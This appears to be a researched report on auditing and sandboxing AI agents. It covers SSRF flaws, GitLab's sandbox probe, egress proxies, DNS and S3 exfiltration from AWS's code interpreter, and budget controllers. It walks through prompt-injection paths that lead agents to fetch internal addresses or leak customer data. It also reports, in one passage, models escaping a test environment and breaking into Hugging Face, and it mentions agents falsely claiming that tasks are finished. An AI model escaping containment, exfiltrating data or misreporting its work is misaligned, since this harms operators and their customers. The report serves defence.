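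AgentLens examined five open-source coding agents, taking about 40 minutes per agent. It marked 535 components as possibly weak, derived 70 paths and confirmed 44 flaws. Twelve of the flaws have CVE numbers, including one for an SSRF flaw. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these five agents, so the detection rate is unknown.

To estimate how often AgentLens detects flaws, Lv and colleagues tested it on 20 published flaws in OpenClaw version 2026.3.8. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, might have seen the published reports in training, so they also ran the model three times without AgentLens. It found none, two and two of the flaws, which suggests that memory explains little of the result. With only 20 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 51% to 91% even if the sample were random.

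AgentLens raised no false alarms largely because it reports only flaws it has triggered. It therefore misses any flaw that its conversations don't trigger. In five runs on the coding agent Aider, it confirmed seven or eight flaws each time, so a single run can miss one.

Lv and colleagues, who developed AgentLens, also ran two competing tools on Aider. AgentFuzz, which tests agents with single prompts, sent 30 messages, but none reached a dangerous operation. Agent Audit, which only analyzes code, found three real flaws among many false alarms, while AgentLens found eight. In their test on Langflow, another agent platform, AgentFuzz found three flaws, Agent Audit none and AgentLens eleven.

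### The missing address check in Aider

When a message to Aider contains a web address, one function extracts it and asks the user to confirm the fetch, and another fetches the page. Neither function checks where the address leads, so Aider will request a cloud machine's metadata address if the user agrees. OpenClaw's media downloads had the same gap before the first fix.

AgentLens tested this with a project whose README, the file that introduces a project to developers, presented the metadata address as a source of documentation. The first prompt told Aider to read the README. The second told it to write a function that used the address and to fetch the address to test the connection. Aider's built-in scraper requested the address in the second and third turns, and AgentLens confirmed the flaw by observing these requests.

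The test shows that Aider lacks an address check, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could exploit the gap. AgentLens generated both the README and the user's messages, one of which asked for the fetch. A real attacker would control only the README and need the user to request the page and confirm. Lv and colleagues report requests to the metadata address but do not claim to have obtained credentials.

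The public records of the flaw, CVE-2026-10177, are less reliable than the test. According to VulDB's *Enviar #819911* (2026), the report submitted to that database in May, Aider attempts the fetch "without warning the user", but the paper describes a request for confirmation. NVD's *CVE-2026-10177 Detail* (2026) places the flaw in api_docs.py. According to the paper, Aider wrote that file during the test, so a developer who followed the record would look for the missing check in the wrong place. OSV's *CVE-2026-10177* (2026), modified on 7 August, still lists that file.

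The flaw has a severity score of 2.1, compared with 6.3 for OpenClaw's unchecked media downloads under the same version of the scoring formula. According to an NVD note from 31 May, a proposed fix was awaiting acceptance.

### ClawAudit, which searches code for known patterns

Zhang and colleagues collected their 446 samples of vulnerable OpenClaw code to test ClawAudit, a set of rules for finding flaws without running the agent. A typical rule looks for a dangerous operation with no safeguard nearby, such as a function that fetches from a model-supplied address but never checks that address. The researchers wrote 47 rules for the code scanner Semgrep and 30 for another, CodeQL. They based the rules on 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026 and tested them on 217 published on or after that date.

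The new rules raised Semgrep's detection rate on the later advisories from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. Seven of these advisories concerned SSRF. With the new rules, Semgrep detected five of them, up from two, and CodeQL detected six, up from none.

The two studies count success differently, so CodeQL's 75.1% can't be compared directly with AgentLens's 75%. ClawAudit gets credit for a flaw if it flags any line in any file that the developers changed to repair the flaw, even if the line is unrelated to it, so a tool that flagged every file would score 100%.

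| | AgentLens | ClawAudit with Semgrep | ClawAudit with CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known OpenClaw flaws found | 15 of 20 | 145 of 217 | 163 of 217 |
| What counts as finding a flaw | Triggering it in the running agent | An alert in a file that the repair changed | An alert in a file that the repair changed |
| False alarms | None in the test on 20 flaws | 22 of 25 sampled alerts | 22 of 25 sampled alerts |

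The false alarms come from a scan of OpenClaw's full code as it stood on 5 June 2026. Semgrep produced 3,473 alerts and CodeQL 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 from each and judged 44 of the 50 false. The other six matched the pattern their rule describes, but the reviewer did not have to show that anyone could exploit them. The share of correct alerts in the full scan may be lower than the sample's 12%, because the sample was spread across the rules and the rules that fired most often produced no correct alerts in it. Narrow rules did better, and one of the six correct alerts came from a rule about fetching addresses supplied from outside.

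Pattern rules also often miss flaws that consist of a missing list entry. ClawAudit detected 37.5% of incomplete denylists with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. The address ranges missing from OpenClaw's blocked list were this kind of flaw.

### What people and tools each find

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, argue that detecting different flaws requires different kinds of evidence. Their team at Tencent built AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source set of security tests for agents. Some tests identify server software with known flaws, and others analyze the code of tools or converse with a live agent. Reading code can reveal an unsafe flow of data, but a tester has to interact with a deployed agent to learn how it behaves.

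AI-Infra-Guard tests for SSRF by prompting the agent in several ways to fetch a page that contains a secret token, and reports a flaw only if the token appears in the reply. This check prevents most false alarms, but the test misses requests whose results the agent never repeats. The tester must put the token at an address that the agent should not reach, because fetching it from an ordinary public page would show only that the agent can browse the web.

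IBM's most serious findings were in the agent's environment: unrestricted outbound traffic, reachable internal storage and files left over from other sessions. AgentLens runs an agent in the auditor's own test environment, and ClawAudit reads only source code, so neither would detect missing network rules in a company's cloud. The human testers found these problems because they kept going after their first success, using an injected instruction to get a shell and then using the shell to reach the storage.

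Eykholt and colleagues don't say how many attacks they tried, so readers cannot tell how much of each product they covered. Automated audit tools can search an entire codebase and repeat the search after every change. They can also find some of the same tricks as human testers. In Roo-Code, another coding agent, AgentLens found that attackers could hide instructions in README comments, much as IBM's testers hid theirs in GitHub issues. An operator could use the tools to check the code regularly and still need people to test the deployed system.

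### Spending limits and completion reports

None of these audits reports testing a spending limit or an agent's claim to have finished its work. IBM's testers tried to introduce harmful code, steal data and run commands. Zhang and colleagues excluded denial of service that appears only when a program runs, which would include a costly loop. They kept 17 flaws involving exhausted resources, but only where the code showed a fault such as a missing size check. The conversational tests by Yang and colleagues cover data leaks, misuse of tools, injected instructions and unauthorised access. These tests count the messages sent to the agent only to control the cost of the audit.

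AgentLens came closest to covering finished work. One of the flaws it published let Aider save code to a project without running the project's automatic checks, but AgentLens did not test whether Aider reports its results truthfully. None of the twelve published flaws concerns spending, though Lv and colleagues have not described the unpublished ones in detail.

Security audits tend to miss runaway costs and false claims that a task is finished, probably because they start from what an attacker could gain, and these failures can occur without an attacker. Operators have to test for them separately. For example, an operator can give the agent a small budget and a payment tool that always fails, then compare the bill with the budget and the agent's final message with the payment ledger.

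## GitLab's agent sandbox and how to test its network rules

IBM's testers opened a connection out of the GitHub assistant's server because no rule restricted its outbound traffic. GitLab, a platform where companies store, test and release software, restricts its agents with a sandbox. In late 2026 it published a test that customers can run to see what an agent in the sandbox can reach.

### How the sandbox handles a request

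On GitLab Duo Agent Platform, agents work in automated tasks called flows. Many flows run on a runner, a machine that executes a project's automated jobs. GitLab runs these flows inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime (SRT), a program that limits which files and network addresses they can access. Each of these flows can write only to its working directory and a temporary folder, and it cannot read the folder that normally holds a user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines.

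SRT intercepts every network request and compares its destination with a list of permitted domains. The list always includes the local machine, the computer that hosts the flow's container, the customer's own GitLab site, and GitLab's Duo Workflow Service. On Linux, according to Agentic AI's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*, SRT combines filtering proxies with an isolated network namespace. A namespace gives a program its own view of the machine's network, and a new one has no link to the outside, so a program in the sandbox depends on the proxies to reach the internet.

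The proxy applies its rules in a fixed order. It first allows requests to the four permanent destinations. It then refuses any domain on the denylist, allows any domain on the allowlist, and refuses everything else with error 403, the web's standard code for a forbidden request. Putting the company's own GitLab site on the denylist should therefore have no effect.

### Group rules and project rules

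The owner of a top-level group, which usually contains all of an organisation's projects, sets a baseline for these lists, and each project can adjust it in a configuration file. A checkbox in the group's settings controls how far projects can adjust the baseline. Ticking it puts the group in flexible mode, and unticking it puts the group in strict mode. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* gives the rules for combining group and project settings.

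| Setting in the project's file | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed domains | Added to the group's allowlist | Ignored |
| Denied domains | Added to the group's denylist | Added to the group's denylist |
| GitLab's recommended domains | Project can turn them on or off | Project can only turn them off |
| Access to all Unix sockets | Project can turn it on or off | Project can only turn it off |

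In strict mode, a project can only tighten the baseline. If the kettle shop ran its refund agent as a flow in this mode, the agent's developers would have to ask the group's owner to add the payment service's domain. In flexible mode they could add it themselves, but they could not open a domain the owner had denied, because the lists merge and a denial takes precedence.

The other two settings allow more access than their names suggest. The recommended list has more than 150 entries, including code hosts, package registries and cloud storage, and GitLab warns that data could leave through them. Unix sockets connect programs on the same machine. Their traffic has no domain name, so the domain lists do not restrict it.

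### The published test

GitLab's test, Sandbox Probe, is a flow. A user mentions it in a comment on an issue, and an agent runs two fixed scripts and posts their output as a reply. The agent doesn't choose the checks or interpret the results. One script compares expected with actual results, and the other prints the raw output of the commands. GitLab kept that output under 4,096 characters so that the session view would show all of it. Readers can therefore compare the agent's reply with what the script printed.

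The report begins with the sandbox's status. "Active" means that the script found the sandbox's settings and failed to write to a forbidden path. GitLab's default image (the package of software from which the container starts) runs programs as root, the user with full rights, so ordinary file permissions would not have stopped the write. GitLab's hardened image runs programs as a normal user, so a refused write is weaker evidence of a sandbox because file permissions could also have caused it.

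Some of the 14 checks compare the written rules with the settings in force on the runner, and some try to write to permitted and protected paths. The rest request five domains, each in three ways, so that a refusal shows up both in the program making the request and in the proxy's response. The project's file turned on the recommended list, allowed example.com and denied pypi.org, a Python package registry on that list.

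GitLab ran the probe in both modes on 16 October 2026. On 17 November it repeated the flexible-mode run with a version of the probe that added the line about the sandbox's status. All 14 checks gave the expected result in every run.

| Domain | Flexible mode | Strict mode | What the results establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| gitlab.com | Allowed | Allowed | The flow had a working route out |
| registry.npmjs.org | Allowed | Allowed | The recommended list was in force |
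| pypi.org | Blocked | Blocked | A project's denial overrides the recommended list |
| example.com | Allowed | Blocked | Strict mode ignores a project's allowed domains |
| httpbin.org | Blocked | Blocked | The proxy refuses domains on no list |

The results make sense only together. Only the success of registry.npmjs.org shows that the recommended list was on. If the list had been off, pypi.org would have failed even without a denial. The result for example.com in strict mode is informative because the same request succeeded in flexible mode.

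GitLab says the request to gitlab.com succeeded because gitlab.com is one of the permanent destinations. But gitlab.com is also on the recommended list, so the request would have succeeded anyway. To tell which explanation is right, an auditor could turn off the recommended list, or add gitlab.com to the denylist, and check whether the flow still reaches it.

An operator cannot tell from a refusal which rule blocked the request, because the proxy returns the message "blocked-by-allowlist" for every blocked domain, even pypi.org, which the denylist blocked. To find out why a request failed, the operator has to look at the checks on the settings instead.

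### What a test from inside the sandbox cannot prove

The probe's scripts, the programs they call and the agent that posts the report all run in the environment under test, so if someone had tampered with that environment, the scripts could report 14 successes whatever the network allowed. Fixed scripts and raw output protect against an agent that misreads the results, but not against tools that return false results. An auditor can get independent evidence by adding their own server to the list of test domains, marking it as one the sandbox should block, and reading the server's log.

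The probe sends its network requests through the proxy, so even in an honest environment it tests the proxy's decisions but not whether a program could avoid the proxy. The isolated namespace should prevent that. To check, an auditor can run a small program in the flow that ignores the proxy settings and tries to contact the auditor's server directly. If the namespace blocks the attempt, the server's log should stay empty.

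GitLab also notes that traffic to the local machine, link-local addresses and private networks does not pass through the proxy, so the probe leaves these destinations out, and a perfect score is no evidence about them. They are the destinations that OpenClaw's check was supposed to block, and they include the cloud metadata address. The harmless internal target from the OpenClaw tests would work for testing them here too. The probe also cannot test the rule against reading SSH keys, because the default image has no SSH key folder.

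Sandbox Probe also deliberately uses the default image and no setup commands, so its success is weak evidence about a project that uses a different image or adds setup commands. Because switching modes affects every project in a group that uses the platform, GitLab recommends comparing the modes in a group the tester owns. That comparison shows how the modes work, but testing the lists in force for the company's real projects requires a separate run.

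### When the sandbox does not start

The sandbox works only if the image includes SRT, the session runs on a runner, and the job has permission to create namespaces. Some machines forbid namespaces, and custom images often lack SRT or the programs it depends on. If any of these conditions is not met, the flow still runs by default, but the job log shows a warning, the network lists do not apply, and the agent can contact any machine that the runner can.

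GitLab made the sandbox fail open so that flows would keep running on machines that cannot support it. As a result, GitLab says, "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." On such a machine, the group's settings page would still show the allowlist and denylist, and the agent would probably work as usual.

GitLab 19.6 added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it is on and the sandbox is unavailable, the job stops with an error. The setting covers every project and subgroup in the group, and projects cannot turn it off in their own files. If an operator turns it on without testing the runners first, some flows may no longer run.

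GitLab states that the setting cannot guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own image or setup commands. The setting looks for a command named "srt" in the job, and such a project controls which program has that name. A program named "srt" that applied no restrictions might satisfy the requirement.

Setup commands are a risk even when SRT is genuine. They run before the sandbox starts and can read every variable in the flow's environment, including the access token of the user who triggered the flow. If they install packages, code from those packages can run with access to the tokens and without the sandbox's network limits. GitLab's *security considerations* explains that a change to the configuration file affects more people than the person who made it. GitLab reads the file only from a project's main branch and advises customers to require a security reviewer to approve changes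 to it.

SRT has also failed to enforce a policy after starting normally. Before version 0.0.16, it did not properly restrict the network if the policy listed no permitted domains, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. The strictest possible policy could therefore leave the network open. This flaw would not have affected GitLab's flows, because their list always contains the permanent destinations, but an empty list is worth testing wherever else SRT is used.

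### Proxy settings, closed networks and firewalls

For jobs that might run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting traffic with a firewall on the runner's host or a network policy in Kubernetes. A firewall on the host still works if SRT does not start or if a project substitutes its own program. Methods of restricting traffic differ mainly in what a program inside the restricted environment can do to get around them.

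In the June 2026 blog post *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw, an engineer at the AI company V7, compares several ways to do this. The simplest is to name the proxy in environment variables, which are settings that programs can read. Most software uses these settings, but a program that opens its own connection bypasses the proxy.

Docker, a tool for running containers, can take away that option by creating an internal network with no route to the outside. The operator connects the agent only to this network, and the proxy to both this network and an external one. simedw found that the agent can still look up names, contact other ports on the proxy or other containers on the network, and reach services on the host through the network's gateway address. IPv6 can be another way out, because firewall rules for IPv4 do not apply to it.

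V7 therefore adds firewall rules for each run that allow new connections only to the proxy's address and port and drop everything else, including name lookups. The environment variables remain only to help ordinary software find the proxy. The proxy itself looks up each name, checks the address and pins it, which solves the problem that OpenClaw's fix left open on networks where traffic can leave only through a proxy.

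GitHub's firewall for agents, built for its automated-job service GitHub Actions, redirects direct connections instead of dropping them. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes rules in the agent's container that redirect all ordinary web traffic to the proxy by rewriting its destination, even if the program is configured to ignore proxies. Software without proxy support therefore keeps working, whereas under V7's rules it could not connect. After setting the rules, the container gives up the privilege needed to change them. Further rules on the host cover any new containers that the agent starts.

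The two proxies also inspect different amounts of each request. GitHub's normally reads only the site's name, which a program sends unencrypted at the start of a secure connection, but GitHub offers decryption as an option. V7's decrypts the traffic, so it can also check the page and the contents. This requires every program in the sandbox to trust V7's own certificate, which some programs reject.

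GitHub has also published what happens when each part of its firewall fails. If the proxy crashes, connections time out. If the container's rules do not load, the agent's traffic bypasses the proxy, but the host's rules drop it. Traffic escapes only if someone with root access to the host removes the host's rules. GitHub accepts this risk because someone with that access could already read the job's secrets, and each job starts on a fresh machine. GitLab's sandbox, by contrast, can fail open through an ordinary configuration mistake.

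### A network policy for a healthcare fleet

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and a network policy restricts the connections of each pod. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) presents such policies for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company, where an agent could cause a reportable breach by sending patient records to a stranger. Each type of agent has its own allowlist. Research agents can contact the services for models, code and project management, while operations agents can contact the model service and two messaging services.

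Separate lists limit what an attacker gains from one compromised agent. The security audit agent's list is the most sensitive because it contains every machine in the fleet and the cloud metadata address. An attacker who took over that agent could reach more of the company's internal systems than through any other agent.

Maiti reports that the IP addresses of the listed domains change, so operators have to update the policy regularly or use a controller that tracks DNS lookups. Developers also need a way to grant temporary exceptions when an agent needs a new destination.

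The paper is better evidence for the design than for its performance. Maiti presents the architecture as deployed and reports on 90 days of operation, but he also labels the Kubernetes version the "target architecture" and places the fleet on virtual machines. The sample allowlists would not suit the fleet he describes, because it gets its model through Amazon's Bedrock service and none of the lists includes an address for Bedrock.

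### Covering every channel

A network rule gives little protection if the agent can send the same data another way. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (May 2026) recommends applying the same network rules to browsing, email, messaging, shell commands and add-ons. It compares the program that runs an agent to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which enforces limits whatever the user tries to do.

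The researchers examined the open-source agent with the most GitHub stars in each of four categories. OpenClaw and the deliberately small Nanobot had no network filtering by the paper's criteria. IronClaw, designed with security as a main aim, had partial filtering. It applies a list of permitted web addresses to tools that run inside its own sandbox, but tools on separate servers run outside that sandbox. Only NVIDIA's NemoClaw filtered all channels uniformly, by running an entire existing agent inside a sandbox.

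The paper's sample has only one product from each category, so its figure of one agent in four is not an estimate for agents in general. The paper also leaves out hosted coding assistants such as GitLab's, on the grounds that their makers control the environment more tightly. IBM's tests suggest that customers should not assume this is true.

### A scale for the strength of a sandbox

The word "sandbox" can mean anything from a proxy setting to a separate virtual machine. In March 2026, a public project proposed the *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* to tell these apart. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including files, network and credentials, and scores the strength of each separately from 0 to 4. georgebuilds' *agent sandbox taxonomy* briefly defines the levels. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* gives a longer account. It is an opinion article by the chief executive of Coder,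 which sells development environments and so has a commercial interest in how buyers judge them.

The examples in this table apply the definitions to the designs above and are not the project's own scores.

| Strength | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | A GitLab flow whose sandbox did not start, on a runner with no firewall |
| 1 | A program can ignore the limit | Proxy variables alone |
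| 2 | A program inside cannot bypass the limit, but an operator can change it | GitHub's firewall, V7's rules and Kubernetes network policies |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it applies | SRT's network namespace on Linux |
| 4 | The protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox | API keys that V7's proxy adds to requests after they leave |

A single score can hide a weak part. SRT's namespace may deserve a 3, but the proxy that decides which domains to permit is ordinary software and can have flaws. The article gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Working from public accounts, the chief executive gives that environment's network layer a 2. Its only approved exit was a proxy, and the models used a previously unknown flaw in the proxy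 to run code on it. Stronger isolation around the models would not have fixed that flaw.

The scores also assume that the control is working. One setting on the runner can drop GitLab's sandbox from 3 to 0, so a buyer should ask for the score after a failure as well. The project has published scores for 26 products, nearly all based on reading documentation. It supplies a probe for checking the scores against a running sandbox, but the probe would be subject to the same doubts as any test from inside.

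The taxonomy's rule for data theft is useful because it covers more than the network. According to TechRadar, a sandbox addresses this threat only if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. GitHub's firewall alone does not meet the rule, because it deliberately lets the agent read any file that the job's user can read. GitLab's sandbox limits which variables a flow receives, but those variables include a working GitLab token. An agent influenced by an attacker could use that token on the customer's GitLab site, which the proxy always allows it to reach.

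## Amazon's code sandbox and what a domain allowlist leaves open

GitLab's sandbox checks each connection against a list of permitted domains. An agent can still send data out by looking up a domain name without connecting to it, or by sending the data through a permitted service. Researchers found both gaps in a code sandbox that Amazon had described as completely isolated.

### How a name lookup left the sandbox

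Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a set of cloud services for building and running agents. One of them, Code Interpreter, runs programs that a model has written, for example to add up the figures in a spreadsheet. Customers choose how much network access these programs get. Public mode lets the programs reach the whole internet, and VPC mode connects them to a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network that the customer configures. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, originally advertised a third option, Sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access".

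*AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries*, published by the security company BeyondTrust on 16 March 2026, reports that programs in Sandbox mode could still look up any public domain name. In the first test, a program tried to contact a server the researchers controlled. The connection appeared to fail, but the server logged the lookup.

A lookup can carry information out because, as in DNS rebinding, the attacker controls the name server for their own domain. Suppose the refund agent uses Code Interpreter to analyse a spreadsheet of orders, and hidden text in the spreadsheet leads the model to write a harmful program. The program looks up a name that begins with a customer's phone number and ends with the attacker's domain. The sandbox's lookup service has no address for that name, so it forwards the query, which eventually reaches the attacker's name server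 with the phone number in it. The program never connects to the attacker's machine, so a rule that blocks connections does not stop the leak.

The answer can also carry instructions back. BeyondTrust used this two-way channel to control an interpreter remotely and read made-up customer records from S3, Amazon's file storage service.

An attacker would first need to run code in the interpreter, but the interpreter is designed to run code, so a prompt injection could be enough. The damage depended on the interpreter's role, the set of permissions the customer had given it. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket (a named store of files) and every stored secret in the customer's account.

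Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported the same gap to AWS eleven weeks after BeyondTrust did, before either had published. Its researchers had noticed that the sandbox held an S3 address for uploading logs. The sandbox would have to look up that address to use it, so they tried looking up an unrelated domain, and that worked too.

### Amazon's reply and the recommended setting

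AWS reproduced the flaw within three days of BeyondTrust's first report in September 2025. It released a fix on 1 November, withdrew it within weeks, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It scored the flaw 7.5 under CVSS version 3. In a public statement, AWS said that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode allowed lookups so that S3 would work.

That reason covers only lookups of S3's own names. AWS later separated these from other lookups. According to BeyondTrust, AWS closed the channel on 15 April 2026, a month after the disclosure, although parts of BeyondTrust's article still describe the flaw as unfixed. AWS's *Resource management* now says that Sandbox mode provides "limited external network access" and names S3 as the service that programs can reach.

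Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, describes tests of all three modes on 26 April in AWS's Frankfurt region.

| Setting | Could look up an outside name | Could connect to |
|---|---|---|
| Public mode | Yes | Any machine tested |
| Sandbox mode | No | S3 only |
| VPC mode | Yes | The customer's private endpoints |
| VPC mode with a lookup filter | No | The customer's private endpoints |

AWS recommends plain VPC mode to customers who need complete isolation. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* states that tools in this mode have no internet access by default. Gebala's test network had no route to the internet, yet the interpreter still obtained an address for google.com, because a VPC's standard lookup service will look up any name. Gebala did not send data to a name server of his own, but BeyondTrust and Unit 42 used the same route in Sandbox mode.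 A customer who moved from the repaired Sandbox mode to VPC mode and did nothing else could therefore reopen the gap.

AWS's automated compliance check *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* marks interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode as non-compliant, but it checks only the mode, so it would pass an interpreter in a VPC that has no filter.

AWS told Unit 42 that it recommends VPC mode with Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, which filters lookups by name, to prevent leaks through DNS lookups. When Gebala allowed only names under amazonaws.com and repeated the test, the outside lookup failed. VPC mode takes more work than Sandbox mode because the customer has to set up subnets, firewall rules and private endpoints. Gebala's first three attempts to run code in VPC mode timed out because a firewall rule was missing.

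### When a permitted service carries the data

Blocking lookups left the connection to S3 open. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* shows that a program in Sandbox mode could read from and write to other organisations' buckets. S3 serves all of Amazon's customers, so one of those buckets could belong to an attacker. The researcher, Nigel Sood, used an outside bucket to send commands to an interpreter and collect the results, much as BeyondTrust had done with lookups.

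Sood does not call this a vulnerability, because AWS intends the interpreter to use S3. AWS cannot know which buckets each customer needs, and restricting access now could break programs that already depend on it.

Gebala also noticed that data could leave through S3, and suggested giving the interpreter's role fewer permissions. That limits what a harmful program can read from the customer's account, but it doesn't stop the program from sending data out through S3. Sood found that the interpreter could write to a bucket that its owner had opened to the public, even without a role. He recommends VPC mode with a gateway endpoint, a private connection to S3 whose policy can name the permitted buckets, so that the allowlist applies to buckets instead of the whole service.

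Other shared services have the same weakness. AWS advises customers to allow the specific endpoints their agents need rather than broad categories, but a single domain can still host the accounts of millions of strangers. GitLab's recommended list includes code hosts and cloud storage services of this kind.

A permitted service may also be able to connect to other machines. In the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment, the agents reached the internet through a service on the allowlist. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) draws several defences from the incident, using the example of a package proxy, which downloads software libraries for other machines.

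GitLab advises letting the proxy contact only the registries it downloads from. An agent that took over the proxy would then gain access only to those registries. The operator should also block functions the agent never needs, such as administration and configuration. Monitoring is easier than usual because a package proxy normally handles short connections and small downloads. A connection that stays open, a large upload or a series of requests for packages that don't exist would stand out. More generally, GitLab recommends protecting any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

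GitLab reports no tests of these defences, but they would probably differ in strength. Restricting the proxy's own connections works whichever flaw an attacker uses to control the proxy. Blocking a function helps only if the flaw is in that function, and an alert may come after the data has left.

### Narrower permissions and their costs

An operator can allow only part of a domain, but each narrower rule requires additional network controls. AWS's basic filter for domain lookups costs only $0.60 per million queries, according to Gebala. However, AWS's *Network architecture* warns that the filter does not stop a program from connecting directly to a numeric address, which requires no lookup, so the operator still needs a firewall.

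A proxy can also restrict what a program does at a permitted site. Every web request has a method, such as GET to retrieve something or POST to submit something, and a path, which identifies the page or function. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains how OpenShell, the company's sandbox for agents, checks both. Like V7's proxy, OpenShell's must decrypt traffic to check it, and it decrypts only traffic to sites whose policy entry specifies a web protocol. If the operator omits that setting, the proxy checks the destination but not the contents.

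NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* suggests permitting GET requests while blocking POST and PUT, which both send data. This prevents many unwanted changes but is a weak defence against leaks, because the agent writes the web address in a GET request and can put data there. NVIDIA's sample read-only rule permits GET on every path. To limit leaks, the rule would have to list the few paths the agent needs and restrict what the agent can add after them.

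Decryption has its own drawbacks. As with V7's proxy, programs in the sandbox must trust the operator's certificate. Cloudflare (2026) creates a separate certificate authority, which issues such certificates, for every sandbox and keeps its private key outside, so sandboxes never share a key. Freestyle, which runs sandboxes for agents, warns its users that the machine that decrypts the traffic also has access to passwords, cookies and message contents in plain text. This access makes the machine a valuable target. Inspection may also cover only ordinary web traffic. Cloudflare's request handlers receive only traffic on ports 80 and 443, so the operator has to control the other ports in some other way.

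OpenShell can also allow only one program to contact a given destination. In an example from NVIDIA, the package installer pip may contact the Python package registry but not GitHub, while Claude Code may contact GitHub but not the registry. The proxy must be able to identify which program opened each connection, which a proxy elsewhere on the network ordinarily cannot do. But if an operator permits a general tool such as the Python interpreter, every Python script the agent writes gets the same access.

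Credentials need separate treatment, because an agent that holds an access token can leak it. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that, like V7's, adds the token to a request after the request leaves the sandbox. The proxy can use a different token for each sandbox and record every request. Its rules can also change during a run, for instance to allow software downloads at the start and block them afterwards. OpenShell does something similar for requests to language models. According to NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, its router removes any credentials the program sent and inserts the real ones.

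Keeping the token outside prevents theft but not misuse. An attacker who controls the refund agent could still make it request refunds, and the proxy would authorise them.

### A permitted request with harmful content

All these rules would allow a request with an approved destination, method, program and credential, whatever the request contained. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues try to address this problem in their August 2026 proposal, *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*. They accept that fixed rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but cannot stop it from sending too much information to an approved one.

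In the proposed design, each agent would have a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts everything the agent sends. A control plane that the agent cannot reach would give the sidecars their policies. For each request, the sidecar would either apply fixed rules or examine the context more slowly, depending on the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk. It could then allow the request, remove part of it, refuse it or ask a person.

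The refund agent has to send photographs to its image model, so the shop permits POST requests to that service. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent add a list of customers' home addresses to the text sent with the kettle photograph. Fixed rules would allow the request. The examination of context would apply a rule about who may send what kind of information to whom, and for what purpose. Tran and colleagues take this approach from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The image service may receive a photograph to assess damage, but it has no reason to receive home addresses, so the sidecar would remove the list and forward the photograph.

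This works only if the sidecar examines the context. If the policy rates the image service as low risk, the request is checked only against the fixed rules and passes. The sidecar also has to recognise the addresses, which is harder if the model has translated or encoded them. It relies partly on information from the agent about the task, and Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker could manipulate that information to get a forbidden transfer approved.

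The design also brings back some of the uncertainty it was meant to remove. Tran and colleagues criticise earlier defences for having a model apply the privacy rules, which makes enforcement only probable. Yet their control plane distributes a list of "approved models for semantic evaluation", so a model would judge at least some requests. That model is separate from the agent, which is an improvement, but it may still have to read an attacker's text. The proposal includes no experiment, so nobody knows how often the sidecar would be wrong or how much it would slow an agent down.

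A fraudulent refund is a harder case than the leaked addresses. Suppose a customer sends a photograph of someone else's broken kettle and the agent requests a refund of $38. The request contains no information that the payment service should not have, and it matches the agent's task. To refuse it, the sidecar would need evidence about the kettle that is not in the request. The shop could have the sidecar refer every refund to a person, but then the agent would save the shop much less work.

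## A spending limit for one task: OpenAI's published controller

Network rules can block an agent from a forbidden service, but they do not limit how often it uses a permitted one. The model is itself a permitted service, and its provider charges for every call. In August 2026 OpenAI published code for a small controller that gives each task its own budget and refuses any model call that might exceed it. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) explains the code. Programs use the Responses API to send prompts to OpenAI's models.

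### How the controller approves a call

The controller keeps track of a task's budget, the money already spent, and the money reserved for calls still in progress. It allows another call only if this holds:

spent + reserved + maximum cost of the next call ≤ budget

To find the maximum cost, the controller gets a token count for the prompt from OpenAI's service, multiplies it by the highest input price that could apply, and adds the price of the longest response the operator permits. It sends the same length limit with the request, so the model cannot produce a longer response.

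If the maximum cost fits within the remaining budget, the controller reserves that amount and makes the call. The response includes the number of tokens used, so the controller can work out the actual cost, add it to the money spent and return the rest of the reservation to the budget.

A lock makes the comparison and the reservation a single operation. Without it, two calls could read the same balance, each pass the check, and together overspend. This is a check-to-use gap like the one in OpenClaw's web requests, except that here the balance changes instead of the address.

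If the controller cannot determine what a call cost, for example because the connection broke or the response gave no token counts, it keeps the reservation and refuses all further calls for that task. OpenAI explains that a request may keep running, and costing money, after the program stops waiting for it. The developer must also turn off automatic retries, since a retry could send a second chargeable request under the same reservation.

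### The support-ticket example

In OpenAI's example, which uses prices OpenAI invented, support ticket #4821 is a question about when an order will arrive. The ticket has a budget of $0.02, the prompt has 1,200 tokens, and the operator limits each response to 250 tokens.

Input has three prices because the provider can save its computation for the beginning of a prompt in a cache. The provider charges extra for writing to the cache with some models, and discounts later calls that reuse the saved part. The price that will apply isn't known in advance, so the controller assumes the highest for every input token.

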